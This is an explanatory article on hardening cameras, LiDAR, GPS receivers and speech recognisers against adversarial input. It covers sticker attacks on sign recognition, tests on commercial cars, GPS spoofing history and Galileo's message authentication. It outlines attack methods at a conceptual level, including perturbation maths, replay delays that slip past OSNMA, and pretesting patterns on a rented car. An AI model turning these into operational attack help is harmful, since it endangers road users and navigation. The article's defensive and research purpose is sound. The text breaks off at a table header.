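# Hardening AI perception and speech systems against adversarial sensor and audio attacks before they become critical infrastructure

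## What does it mean to attack an AI system through its sensors or microphone?

In an attack through sensors or a microphone, someone tries to make an AI system act wrongly by giving it false input from outside, without breaking into its computer. The usual targets are machines that act on input from cameras, microphones or other sensors, such as driverless cars, drones, face-recognition gates and voice assistants. Their perception system consists of the sensors and the models that turn raw measurements into a picture of the surroundings. A few stickers on a road sign can cause such a system to misread the sign. A change too slight for listeners to notice can cause a speech recogniser to transcribe a recording as a sentence that nobody spoke.

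Two research communities study these attacks, and they do not always use the same terms. Machine-learning researchers mostly start with the data that reach a model, and hardware-security researchers with the sensor and its circuits. The closest thing to a shared vocabulary is the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most attacks through sensors are what the taxonomy calls "evasion" attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a finished model that is in use. In a "poisoning" attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.

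### The path of a signal

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign falls on the image sensor in the car's camera. The sensor turns the light into an electrical signal, and a converter turns that signal into numbers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) describes the same chain for sensors in general, in which a physical property becomes a voltage or a resistance, an analog-to-digital converter digitises it, and a microcontroller processes the result.

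Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide a car's vision system into four stages. The first is sensing. In the second, data processing, software filters, synchronises and calibrates the measurements and may fuse those from several sensors. In the third, models detect, classify and track objects, and the fourth outputs a list of those objects with their positions, speeds and labels. A planning module uses that list to choose a path, and a control module steers, accelerates or brakes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct.

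The sensors that matter most here are these:

- A camera records light as a grid of pixel values. It is cheap and gives the most information about what an object is, but it does poorly in the dark.
- LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and its output is a cloud of points in three dimensions.
- Radar does something similar with radio waves. It also measures speed and works in fog and rain, at a lower resolution.
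- A satellite receiver calculates position and time from the signals of GNSS, the satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo.
- A motion sensor measures acceleration and rotation. Drones need it to stay level, and vehicles use it to estimate their position when satellite signals fail.
- A microphone turns the pressure of sound waves into a voltage. The digitised sound then goes to a speech recogniser, or to an audio language model, which takes sound as input directly and not only as a transcript.

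### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can change the scene in front of a sensor with stickers, projected images, or oddly shaped or reflective objects. The sensor measures the scene correctly, but the error occurs in the model.

Injecting a signal into the sensor works differently because it makes the measurement itself false. A laser can add points to a LiDAR point cloud, and a transmitter can imitate navigation satellites. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, a 2021 survey, distinguishes two forms. In-band signals lie within the range the sensor is built to measure, such as a bright lamp that blinds a light sensor. Out-of-band signals lie outside that range or enter through parts not designed as receivers. Examples include infrared light in a camera meant for visible light, ultrasound in a microphone meant for speech, and sound that shakes a gyroscope. The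 distinction matters to designers because a filter can in principle remove an out-of-band signal with little effect on the true measurement, whereas filtering out every in-band signal would remove the true measurement too.

The third way to attack is to alter a recording after it has been digitised. If a system accepts files from anyone, as a transcription service does, the attacker doesn't need to break in. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that slightly changes a waveform so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as any text the attacker chooses. The attack in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026), which erases objects from a live camera feed before the detector receives it, is much closer to ordinary hacking because it assumes the attacker already has unauthorised access to the device or the video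 stream.

Most published work concerns the early part of the path from sensor to decision. Of the 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 manipulate the raw sensor input. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that run on large general-purpose models, records 58 attacks, 29 of them at the sensors.

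### Why this differs from ordinary hacking

An ordinary intruder needs a way into the computer or network, such as a stolen password or a flaw in a program. Defenders respond with access controls, software updates and encryption. These measures don't stop someone from aiming a laser at a vehicle's sensors from the roadside, because that attack doesn't require breaking into the computer or network.

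Cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital devices, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write, but it cannot authenticate the measurement itself. An encrypted cable between camera and computer protects a picture of a doctored sign as well as it protects a picture of a clean one. Sealing the sensor, converter and processor in one chip with a digital output does not help either, since sound at the right frequency has disturbed gyroscopes of that kind. *Sensor Security* (2022) attributes the weakness to the sensing element, which cannot distinguish a legitimate signal from a fake one, and to a controller that accepts whatever arrives. Designers have somewhat more room to defend LiDAR and radar, because these sensors send out their own signal, which a designer can mark.

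The attacker does not have to be present when the attack takes effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), the attacker puts a small scratch on a camera lens beforehand to distort the distances that a model estimates. The attacker needs physical access to the lens once but never enters the camera's electronics, the software or the data path, so an investigator who searched the computer would find no signs of intrusion.

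### The adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to a picture, calculated to maximise an image classifier's error, could make the classifier mislabel it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The same change often caused a second network, trained on different data, to misclassify the picture too.

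The usual definition takes a model f and an input x with the correct label y, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is the input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, the bars denote a measure of its size, and ε is the largest size the definition allows. Under the max norm, no single pixel or sound sample may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers choose a small ε as a proxy for the change being unnoticeable to people. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do.

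*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple model to show why a tiny change can have a large effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change increases the total, so with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the total rises by ε × m × n.

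A picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives a model 10,000 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in size and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, so that every change pushes the score the same way, each pixel contributes only 0.0001, but the total shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. This is about as large as the score of an ordinary picture. If the pixel values are around 1 and the weights are positive and negative at random, the products largely cancel, and the score is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Random noise of the same strength as the attack also largely cancels, so it shifts the score by only about 0.01. This is why a model can work well on a grainy image and still fail on an adversarial one that looks cleaner.

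Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of the range from "no ink" to "ink", though the digits were still readable. For a deep network, they calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error, then changed every pixel by the same amount, ε, in that direction. A change no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store was enough to change the label one well-known image network gave a picture.

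The calculation does not fully explain what happens in deep networks, because it assumes that the network behaves like a weighted sum near the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, and the network's output bent more often along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The calculation's claim about the number of inputs has held up better. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that for a convolutional network (the standard type for images) with random weights, a single calculated step flips the decision with at least 95% probability. The step's length is on the order of the input's own length divided by the square root of the number of inputs, so it shrinks relative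 to the input as images get larger. The proof covers untrained networks with smooth activation functions, and the evidence for trained networks remains experimental.

A sticker does not fit the definition neatly, because it changes a few pixels a great deal and has to work from many angles and distances and in changing light. Researchers therefore limit the sticker's area or how noticeable it is, rather than the change per pixel, and still call it an adversarial example.

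### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of gray-box attackers in between, such as one who knows the structure but not the parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they let evaluators test a system against the worst case. For the same reason, evaluators use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

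Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it and use that attack on the original, which can work because models share many of their weaknesses. For driverless cars, Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while most work on LiDAR and radar assumed the attacker had inside knowledge.

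Spoofing aims to make a sensor or voice system accept a false signal as real, while jamming aims to drown out the real signal so that the sensor measures nothing useful. A jammed satellite receiver loses its position, which the system can notice, whereas a spoofed one keeps reporting a wrong position. NIST similarly distinguishes "integrity violations", which make a system produce the wrong output, from "availability breakdowns", which deny its users timely service. The two pairs do not match exactly, because jamming can also produce a wrong output. For example, an attacker can hide a real car from a radar by swamping the radar with a strong signal, if the software reads the missing echo as an empty road.

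### From a wrong output to harm

If a model misreads a sign, whether anyone is harmed depends on what happens next. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced each attack from the injected signal, through errors in individual components, to a physical result such as a collision.

One example is a LiDAR attack that creates a ghost car to force an emergency stop. Modern sensors make it hard to place the ghost less than about five metres in front of the targeted vehicle, so a ghost farther away looks more feasible. If the ghost appears in frame after frame and seems to move, the tracking software treats it as a real vehicle, the prediction software projects its course into the targeted vehicle's path, and the planner brakes hard. A ghost that appears in only a single frame would probably have no effect.

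Later stages can suppress an error or enlarge it. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, may skip prediction for an object that barely moves, which would defeat an attack that relies on a wrong forecast for a parked car. But when Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded driving data, the tracker discarded the car's history and the prediction for it disappeared. Few researchers test this far down the chain. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, only 4 had been tested on a system that combines several sensors. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* calls the size of a pixel change a poor guide to physical risk and recommends measuring collisions and deviations from the planned path.

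### What a threat model must state

A threat model states which attacker a system is supposed to withstand. Without one, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the effect the attacker wants) has no clear meaning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, adds that rates obtained under different threat models or for different goals are not comparable. Three attacks from 2026 show how far assumptions about the attacker can differ. One of them, in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), uses infrared light to interfere with traffic sign recognition.

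| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Access and equipment | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* | A wrong distance to a chosen object | Approximate camera configuration and family of model | One visit to the lens | Only beforehand |
| *The Spectrum Strikes Back* | A wrong reading of a traffic sign | None of the model's internals, but whether the camera lacks an infrared filter | Cheap electronics mounted at the sign | Only beforehand |
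| *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* | An object missing from the video | No prior knowledge of where the object is | Unauthorised access to the device or video stream | Control of the stream during the attack |

A description of the attacker's goal has to specify the effect that matters, since making a detector miss a sign in one frame is much easier than making a car drive through a junction. The attacker's knowledge includes what they know about the sensor and the defence as well as the model. Equipment determines the cost and skill an attack requires. Gupta and Passerone estimate that a printed patch against a camera requires little, a calibrated laser against LiDAR requires more, and a programmable radio against radar requires somewhat more than the laser. The distance between the attacker and the sensor also matters, as does the distance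 between the vehicle and the false object.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how many times they can try. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker can make twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A voice assistant that answers every sound in a room may allow that many attempts within minutes, while a car passes a given sign only once. Queries the attacker makes in advance, on their own copy of the system, need to be counted separately because the victim never sees them.

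## Which attacks work outside the laboratory?

Research on physical attacks against sign recognition began with stop signs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry kept an object detector from finding a sign by replacing the sign's face with a printed poster. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues hid a sign from a detector by putting stickers on part of it. They also used stickers to make a detector report a sign that was not there. The press widely covered these experiments as a danger to self-driving cars.

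Designers calculate a sticker's pattern against many views at once so that it works from different positions and in different light. Even so, the success of the 2018 stickers depended heavily on the detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists a success rate of 63.5% against the detector for which Eykholt's team had designed the stickers, and 18.9% against other detectors. All of these detectors were research models. Of the six works between 2017 and 2024 that physically hid or faked signs with stickers or posters, only two included a test on a commercial car, and each tested a single car model.

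### Stickers against cars on sale

Wang and colleagues then tried three of these attacks, the 2018 stickers, one from 2019 and one from 2022, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They put up a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign on the roof of a car park and drove towards each at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They noted whether the car displayed the stop sign before reaching it and the speed limit as it passed the sign, which is when a driver needs the information.

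In this black-box test, the team calculated each pattern on one of two public detectors. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave the team five functions to attack. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives. Every run failed in 28 of the combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar research models.

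The other two combinations succeeded in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the only car that recognised both kinds of sign, but no pattern hid the speed limit sign from it. One of them used the 2018 stickers. The manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or a long development cycle may have left an older model in the car, but Wang and colleagues could not establish the cause from outside the system.

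The failures come with two caveats. First, none of the original code was public, so the team had to rebuild all three attacks, with help from their designers. Second, three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works one time in three will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

### Why the car's memory matters

Earlier papers mostly scored an attack by the share of video frames in which it worked. But a driver needs the car to display a sign at the right time, which it can do without detecting the sign in every frame. To test how the four cars used their detections, the team parked each one, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign after it had been hidden for 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds,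 but these cars kept the sign and its location in memory until they had passed it.

With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it, because a single detection is enough to store it. An attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability p at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, then:

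- hiding a sign succeeds with probability pᵐ
- faking a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A car that needs a tenth of a second to register a sign has roughly 20 chances to do so over the last 30 metres at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it for the whole approach only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An attack that makes a false sign appear just 5% of the time at each chance succeeds at least once in 64% of approaches (1 − 0.95²⁰). Scored frame by frame, the hiding attack would look 18 times better.

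The result depends a lot on the number of moments. Wang and colleagues use two to five in their numerical analysis, because their experiments established only that one second is long enough to store a sign. With five moments, the same hiding attack succeeds 59% of the time and the same faking attack 23%. The formula also simplifies by treating the moments as independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so successes and failures tend to come in runs, which makes hiding easier and faking harder than the formula implies.

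The team rescored the three hiding attacks on research models using a version of this formula, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of times needed to store a sign. The last two columns below assume a white-box attacker.

| Hiding attack | Reported success on unfamiliar research models | Commercial combinations in which it worked | Average success per frame, white-box | Estimated success over the whole approach, white-box |
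|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The 2018 attack worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and this drop accounts for much of its low estimate. The estimate may overstate the car's safety, because it counts a detection at 5 metres as a failure of the attack even though a car travelling at 30 mph needs more than 10 metres to stop.

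In the 2019 paper, faking a sign worked much better than hiding one over a whole approach, with estimated success rates of 87.6% and 45.1%. Per frame, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the faking attack in the white-box setting. Against unfamiliar research models, the whole-approach estimates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. The four-car test did not include false signs.

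Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks did so badly on real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed has it. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. The low test speed may also have mattered. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and about 2 seconds at 30 mph, so by the team's formula the cars had far more chances to register a sign than they would have at normal road speeds.

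### How errors spread through a vehicle

Sign recognition is a fairly simple case, because the output is a symbol on a display. Attacks meant to make a vehicle brake or collide have to get through more software. For their review of 121 papers, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph of each attack. Each point in the graph is an attack, an error in one component or a physical result, and each link has a condition that must be met for the error to spread. For instance, a false object in the LiDAR data reaches the planning module only if the software gives LiDAR more weight than the camera when combining the two. The graphs are based on expert judgement. Two researchers drew each one independently and then resolved their disagreements, and 15 specialists reviewed a selection. At least 90% of the specialists rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty.

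The review identifies precision as one common obstacle. An attacker usually needs to cause a particular error, such as making an object appear a certain distance from its true position, and weather, lighting and poor aim make this harder. Attackers also rarely know the victim's exact sensors and software. One published attack feeds a car false satellite positions to distort its LiDAR picture, but calculating those positions requires the car's LiDAR picture, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

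Many attacks also have to keep working from frame to frame, a property the review calls continuity. Tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so an attack that hides an object must succeed in almost every frame. In one experiment on trajectory prediction, keeping the forecast wrong for six frames was substantially harder than making it wrong for one.

Objects are also harder to fake or hide at close range, because they fill more of the camera image and return more laser points. Yet a false object has to appear near the vehicle's path to force hard braking, and an attack that hides a real obstacle has to keep hiding it as the vehicle approaches. One attack that used physical objects to hide an obstacle from LiDAR worked at distances down to five metres on certain equipment and weakened at shorter distances. The limits on LiDAR spoofing also depend on the sensor's hardware.

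Software later in the pipeline can also make an attack more effective, as with the ghost car, and tracking can bridge the gaps in an intermittent attack. Besides switching a car's label, Zhang and colleagues tested two other errors on recorded driving data. When they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a model that fuses camera and LiDAR missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. When they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. They introduced these errors directly into the data, so the experiments show how errors spread but not that an attacker could cause them on a road.

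The largest gap in the evidence concerns sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' measurements into one estimate. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation were tried against fused sensors. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how an attack would affect a vehicle whose camera may still detect an object that has disappeared from the LiDAR data. Fusion probably protects sign recognition less. Thirteen of the 15 best-selling US brands offer sign recognition, and Wang and colleagues found no mention of any source other than the camera on websites or in manuals for 12 of those 13.

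### Striped patterns and stereo depth

Some vehicles, drones and robots measure distance with a pair of cameras. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and software finds the shift by matching points between them. The distance then follows from

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ shift.

If two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that shifts 20 pixels between their images is 15 metres away. On a surface with regular stripes, however, one stripe in the left image matches several in the right image about equally well. If the software picks a neighbouring stripe 5 pixels away, it measures a shift of either 25 pixels, which gives a distance of 12 metres, or 15 pixels, which gives 20 metres.

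*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the car to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found this weakness across multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern can be enough, and a fence can cause the same error without any attacker.

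Since the error arises when the system matches the two images, the same pattern should carry over between products more easily than a sticker computed for one detector. The university's announcement gives no success rates, so the result is hard to compare with the traffic sign tests. The team also built defences and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed facility. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing a wrong depth. For AI systems, the researchers modified the models instead of only adding more training examples.

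Earlier attacks on stereo depth had mixed results in the physical world. In *DepthVanish*, repeated textures misled stereo systems in digital tests but performed poorly as physical patches until the researchers changed the pattern's layout. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that covers an object and blends it into the background. Its tests included real stereo images, and the texture caused a full driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

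### Attacks on systems in use

There are few documented attacks on deployed cameras and other perception sensors. Satellite-navigation spoofing and voice-cloning fraud have a longer record. The camera cases mostly involve people with an immediate reason to defeat a system, and their methods are crude.

The most common attack outside the laboratory may be the "ghost plate", a vehicle number plate with a transparent film that makes the registration undetectable to cameras. Drivers use illegal plates to avoid fines and charges, and organised criminals use them to move illegal goods, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* (September 2026). Road Safety GB's *“Explosive” report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* gives a parliamentary group's estimate that as many as one vehicle in 15 may carry modified,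 non-compliant plates, only some of which are ghost plates. The British camera network reads about 90 million plates a day, so even a small share of unreadable ones is a large number. The film keeps a readable registration out of the image, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

Armed forces also try to mislead image recognition. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, later explained that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare their targets with stored images, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. By June 2026, Russia was painting vivid stripes on military vehicles to counter Ukrainian drones that use AI. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*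 (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images used to train the classifier. He expects any one design to work only until the other side retrains its model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, which he thinks will happen quickly. It is uncertain whether the stripes save many vehicles. Many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in key decisions, according to Novak's *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (2026).

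In 2023 an anonymous protest group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet, which did not require deceiving a model. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone, an availability breakdown in NIST's terms. KQED counted dozens of such incidents over a few months. The group was campaigning while California's regulator considered letting two companies run driverless taxis around the clock, according to Fortune (2023).

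Calculated patterns have appeared mainly in demonstrations. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes car wraps and clothing by security researcher Bill Swearingen that can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

### Overstated, or not yet tried?

One explanation for the short list is that tests on isolated models overstated the threat. The evidence supports this fairly well for attacks that hide traffic signs. Their success rate was 51.6% on research models but 6.67% on commercial cars, and the white-box estimates also fall sharply when they assume that a car stores a sign after detecting it once.

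It is also possible that few people have had a reason to try. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it, and someone who wants to stop a driverless taxi can use a traffic cone. People have used cheap methods to evade cameras where doing so saves money or protects a military vehicle. A lack of reports is weak evidence anyway, because a driver whose dashboard fails to show a sign has little reason to suspect an attack.

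The 6.67% figure also applies to an attacker who chooses the car and the pattern at random. An attacker who can rent the same model as the victim's car could test several patterns in advance and keep the one that works. On the vulnerable car, two of the six patterns hid the stop sign every time, and the researchers needed little more than two hours to run all the tests on each car.

The published success rates probably exaggerate the danger that attacks that hide signs pose to most cars now on sale, though not to every model. There is less reason for confidence about false signs and false obstacles, because a false sign may need to succeed for only a moment, tracking software can help to sustain a false obstacle, and hardly anyone has tested either on commercial vehicles.

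## Why harden a system before others come to depend on it?

A manufacturer can reasonably ask why it should pay for defences now if hardly anyone attacks the cameras of cars on sale. Satellite navigation is a well-documented case of what happens when protection comes late. The US military gave GPS an encrypted signal for its own use and an open signal for everyone else, but a receiver cannot verify where the open signal came from. President Reagan offered the open signal to civilians in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Airlines and shipping companies then came to depend on it, as did telephone networks and power grids, which used it mostly as a clock.

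### Warnings since the 1990s

In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a plan to phase out every air navigation aid except GPS by 2010. A presidential commission on critical infrastructure counted that plan among the most significant vulnerabilities it had found, and in May 1998 the White House ordered a study of GPS's vulnerability. Security concerns delayed publication for months, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001), and the Department of Transportation released the study on 10 September 2001.

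*Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, called GPS a "tempting target" and concluded that certain critical applications could not use it as their only source of position or time. It also pointed out that power grids and telecommunications relied on GPS in ways that were "not readily apparent". It was more tentative about spoofing, advising the department to find out how real the threat was and to make sure that civilians could get anti-spoofing technology "should the need arise".

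Researchers soon showed that the threat of GPS spoofing was real. Todd Humphreys and colleagues built a portable spoofer at Cornell University in 2008. In 2012 Humphreys's team at the University of Texas made a small helicopter drone descend by feeding it false GPS signals, and in 2013 the team steered a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean. No alarm sounded on the yacht, and its instruments showed it on its intended track.

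The warnings did lead the FAA to drop the idea of relying on GPS alone, and it still runs ground-based radio beacons and landing systems as a backup. Work on authenticating GPS signals has moved much more slowly. A 2021 presidential directive called for an authentication strategy, but in April 2026 the FAA was still working with other departments on a "technical approach and plan", according to Lawrence's *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (2026).

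### The scale of interference

Interference is now routine in some regions. Loss-of-signal events in flight data from IATA, the airlines' trade association, have risen 60% since 2023, according to its head of operations (Careen, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*). EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's aviation agency counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and that a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be added together or turned into one trend.

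Hundreds of spoofing events occur every day in the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and narrow passages such as the Suez Canal, according to EUSPA, the EU's space agency. In June 2026, BNN.LV reported hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace (*GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī*). The same month, *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'* (Pultarova, 2026) described the first map made from space of jamming across Europe and the Middle East. Researchers in Texas and at Stanford traced one powerful source of interference to satellites, according to *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026).

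GPS interference also affects places far from any war. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming disrupted GPS on dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes a 2022 incident near Dallas to spoofing. The incident delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots fell back on ground-based navigation and radar guidance.

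These figures mostly measure disruption rather than injury. Careen stresses that aircraft have other means of navigation and that crews can still fly safely if they lose GPS. They can do so largely because regulators kept the older equipment.

### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, now offers civilians Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), a way to check its messages. An ordinary digital signature on every message would take up too much of a very slow broadcast, so OSNMA mostly uses short tags, each computed from a message and a secret key. Normally the sender and receiver share the key, but a key stored in millions of receivers would soon leak, so Galileo publishes each key after using it.

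The operator generates the keys in advance, starting with a random last key, Kₙ. It then applies a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to get Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ), then Kₙ₋₂ = H(Kₙ₋₁), and so on down to a root key, K₀. The satellites use the keys in the opposite order, starting from the root. Galileo broadcasts K₀ with a full digital signature, which the receiver verifies using a public key from the European GNSS Service Centre.

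After that, each check takes three consecutive periods of 30 seconds:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data m, which describe its orbit and clock.
2. It broadcasts a tag computed from m and the key Kᵢ, which is still secret. The receiver stores the data and the tag but cannot check them yet.
3. It discloses Kᵢ. The receiver computes H(Kᵢ) and confirms that the result is Kᵢ₋₁, which it already trusts. It then computes the tag for the stored data itself and compares it with the one it received.

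A receiver that missed some keys in a tunnel can still check a later one. If the last key it verified was number 100 and it now receives number 103, it applies H three times and should get number 100.

To forge a message, an attacker needs Kᵢ before the satellite discloses it. Earlier keys don't help, because getting from Kᵢ₋₁ to Kᵢ would mean reversing H. Guessing the tag is also impractical, since a 40-bit tag has about 1.1 trillion possible values. But once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags, so the receiver must reject any tag that arrives after its key was due. To do this, the receiver needs a clock that is accurate to within about 30 seconds and set independently of the signal it is checking.

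### What OSNMA does not stop

A receiver works out its position from the navigation message and the time each signal took to arrive. OSNMA authenticates only the message, so an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly late with every tag intact. Delaying one satellite's signal by a microsecond would not trip a clock check that tolerates 30 seconds, but it would make that satellite seem about 300 metres farther away, because radio waves travel that far in a microsecond.

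Galileo's next step, the Signal Authentication Service, addresses part of this gap by encrypting a ranging signal so that an attacker cannot generate a copy in advance. European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that receivers download sections of the code, encrypted with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet disclosed. Once Galileo discloses a key, the receiver decrypts the matching section and looks for it in the signal it recorded. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions this way for the first time outside controlled conditions, using five satellites over two hours. Validation is due in 2027. The service should defeat many kinds of spoofing, but an attacker who relays the encrypted signal with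 a very short delay remains hard to detect by cryptography alone.

Neither service prevents jamming or protects a receiver that lacks the software. The satellites send OSNMA's data in previously reserved fields of the Galileo signal, so older receivers ignore the tags and work as before. Receivers that combine Galileo with other systems also use messages that OSNMA does not authenticate. Cross-checks against motion sensors can catch some of the remaining attacks.

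### Where authentication stands in late 2026

Engineers drew up the first plans for OSNMA in 2013. Public test broadcasts began in November 2021, according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes its early uptake. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU that needs a tachograph, the device that records driving times, has needed one that supports OSNMA. Romania requires authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels. EUSPA counts more than 20 receiver models with the feature, which is still few for a system with over 4 billion users.

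The GPS counterpart, Chimera, is designed to authenticate both the message and the ranging measurement. *Four Pillars of Modernization* (Scott, 2025) is by the engineer who first described how delayed keys could authenticate civil navigation signals, and who has campaigned for better protection for more than 20 years. Chimera's first test in space is on NTS-3, an experimental satellite from the US Air Force's research laboratory, according to The Cipher Brief. NTS-3 launched in August 2025 and is the laboratory's first major navigation demonstration since 1977, according to Albon (2025) in *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*. Albon had reported in March 2025, in *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*, that delays had already reduced its influence on the next GPS satellites.

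| Protection | Available to | Status in late 2026 |
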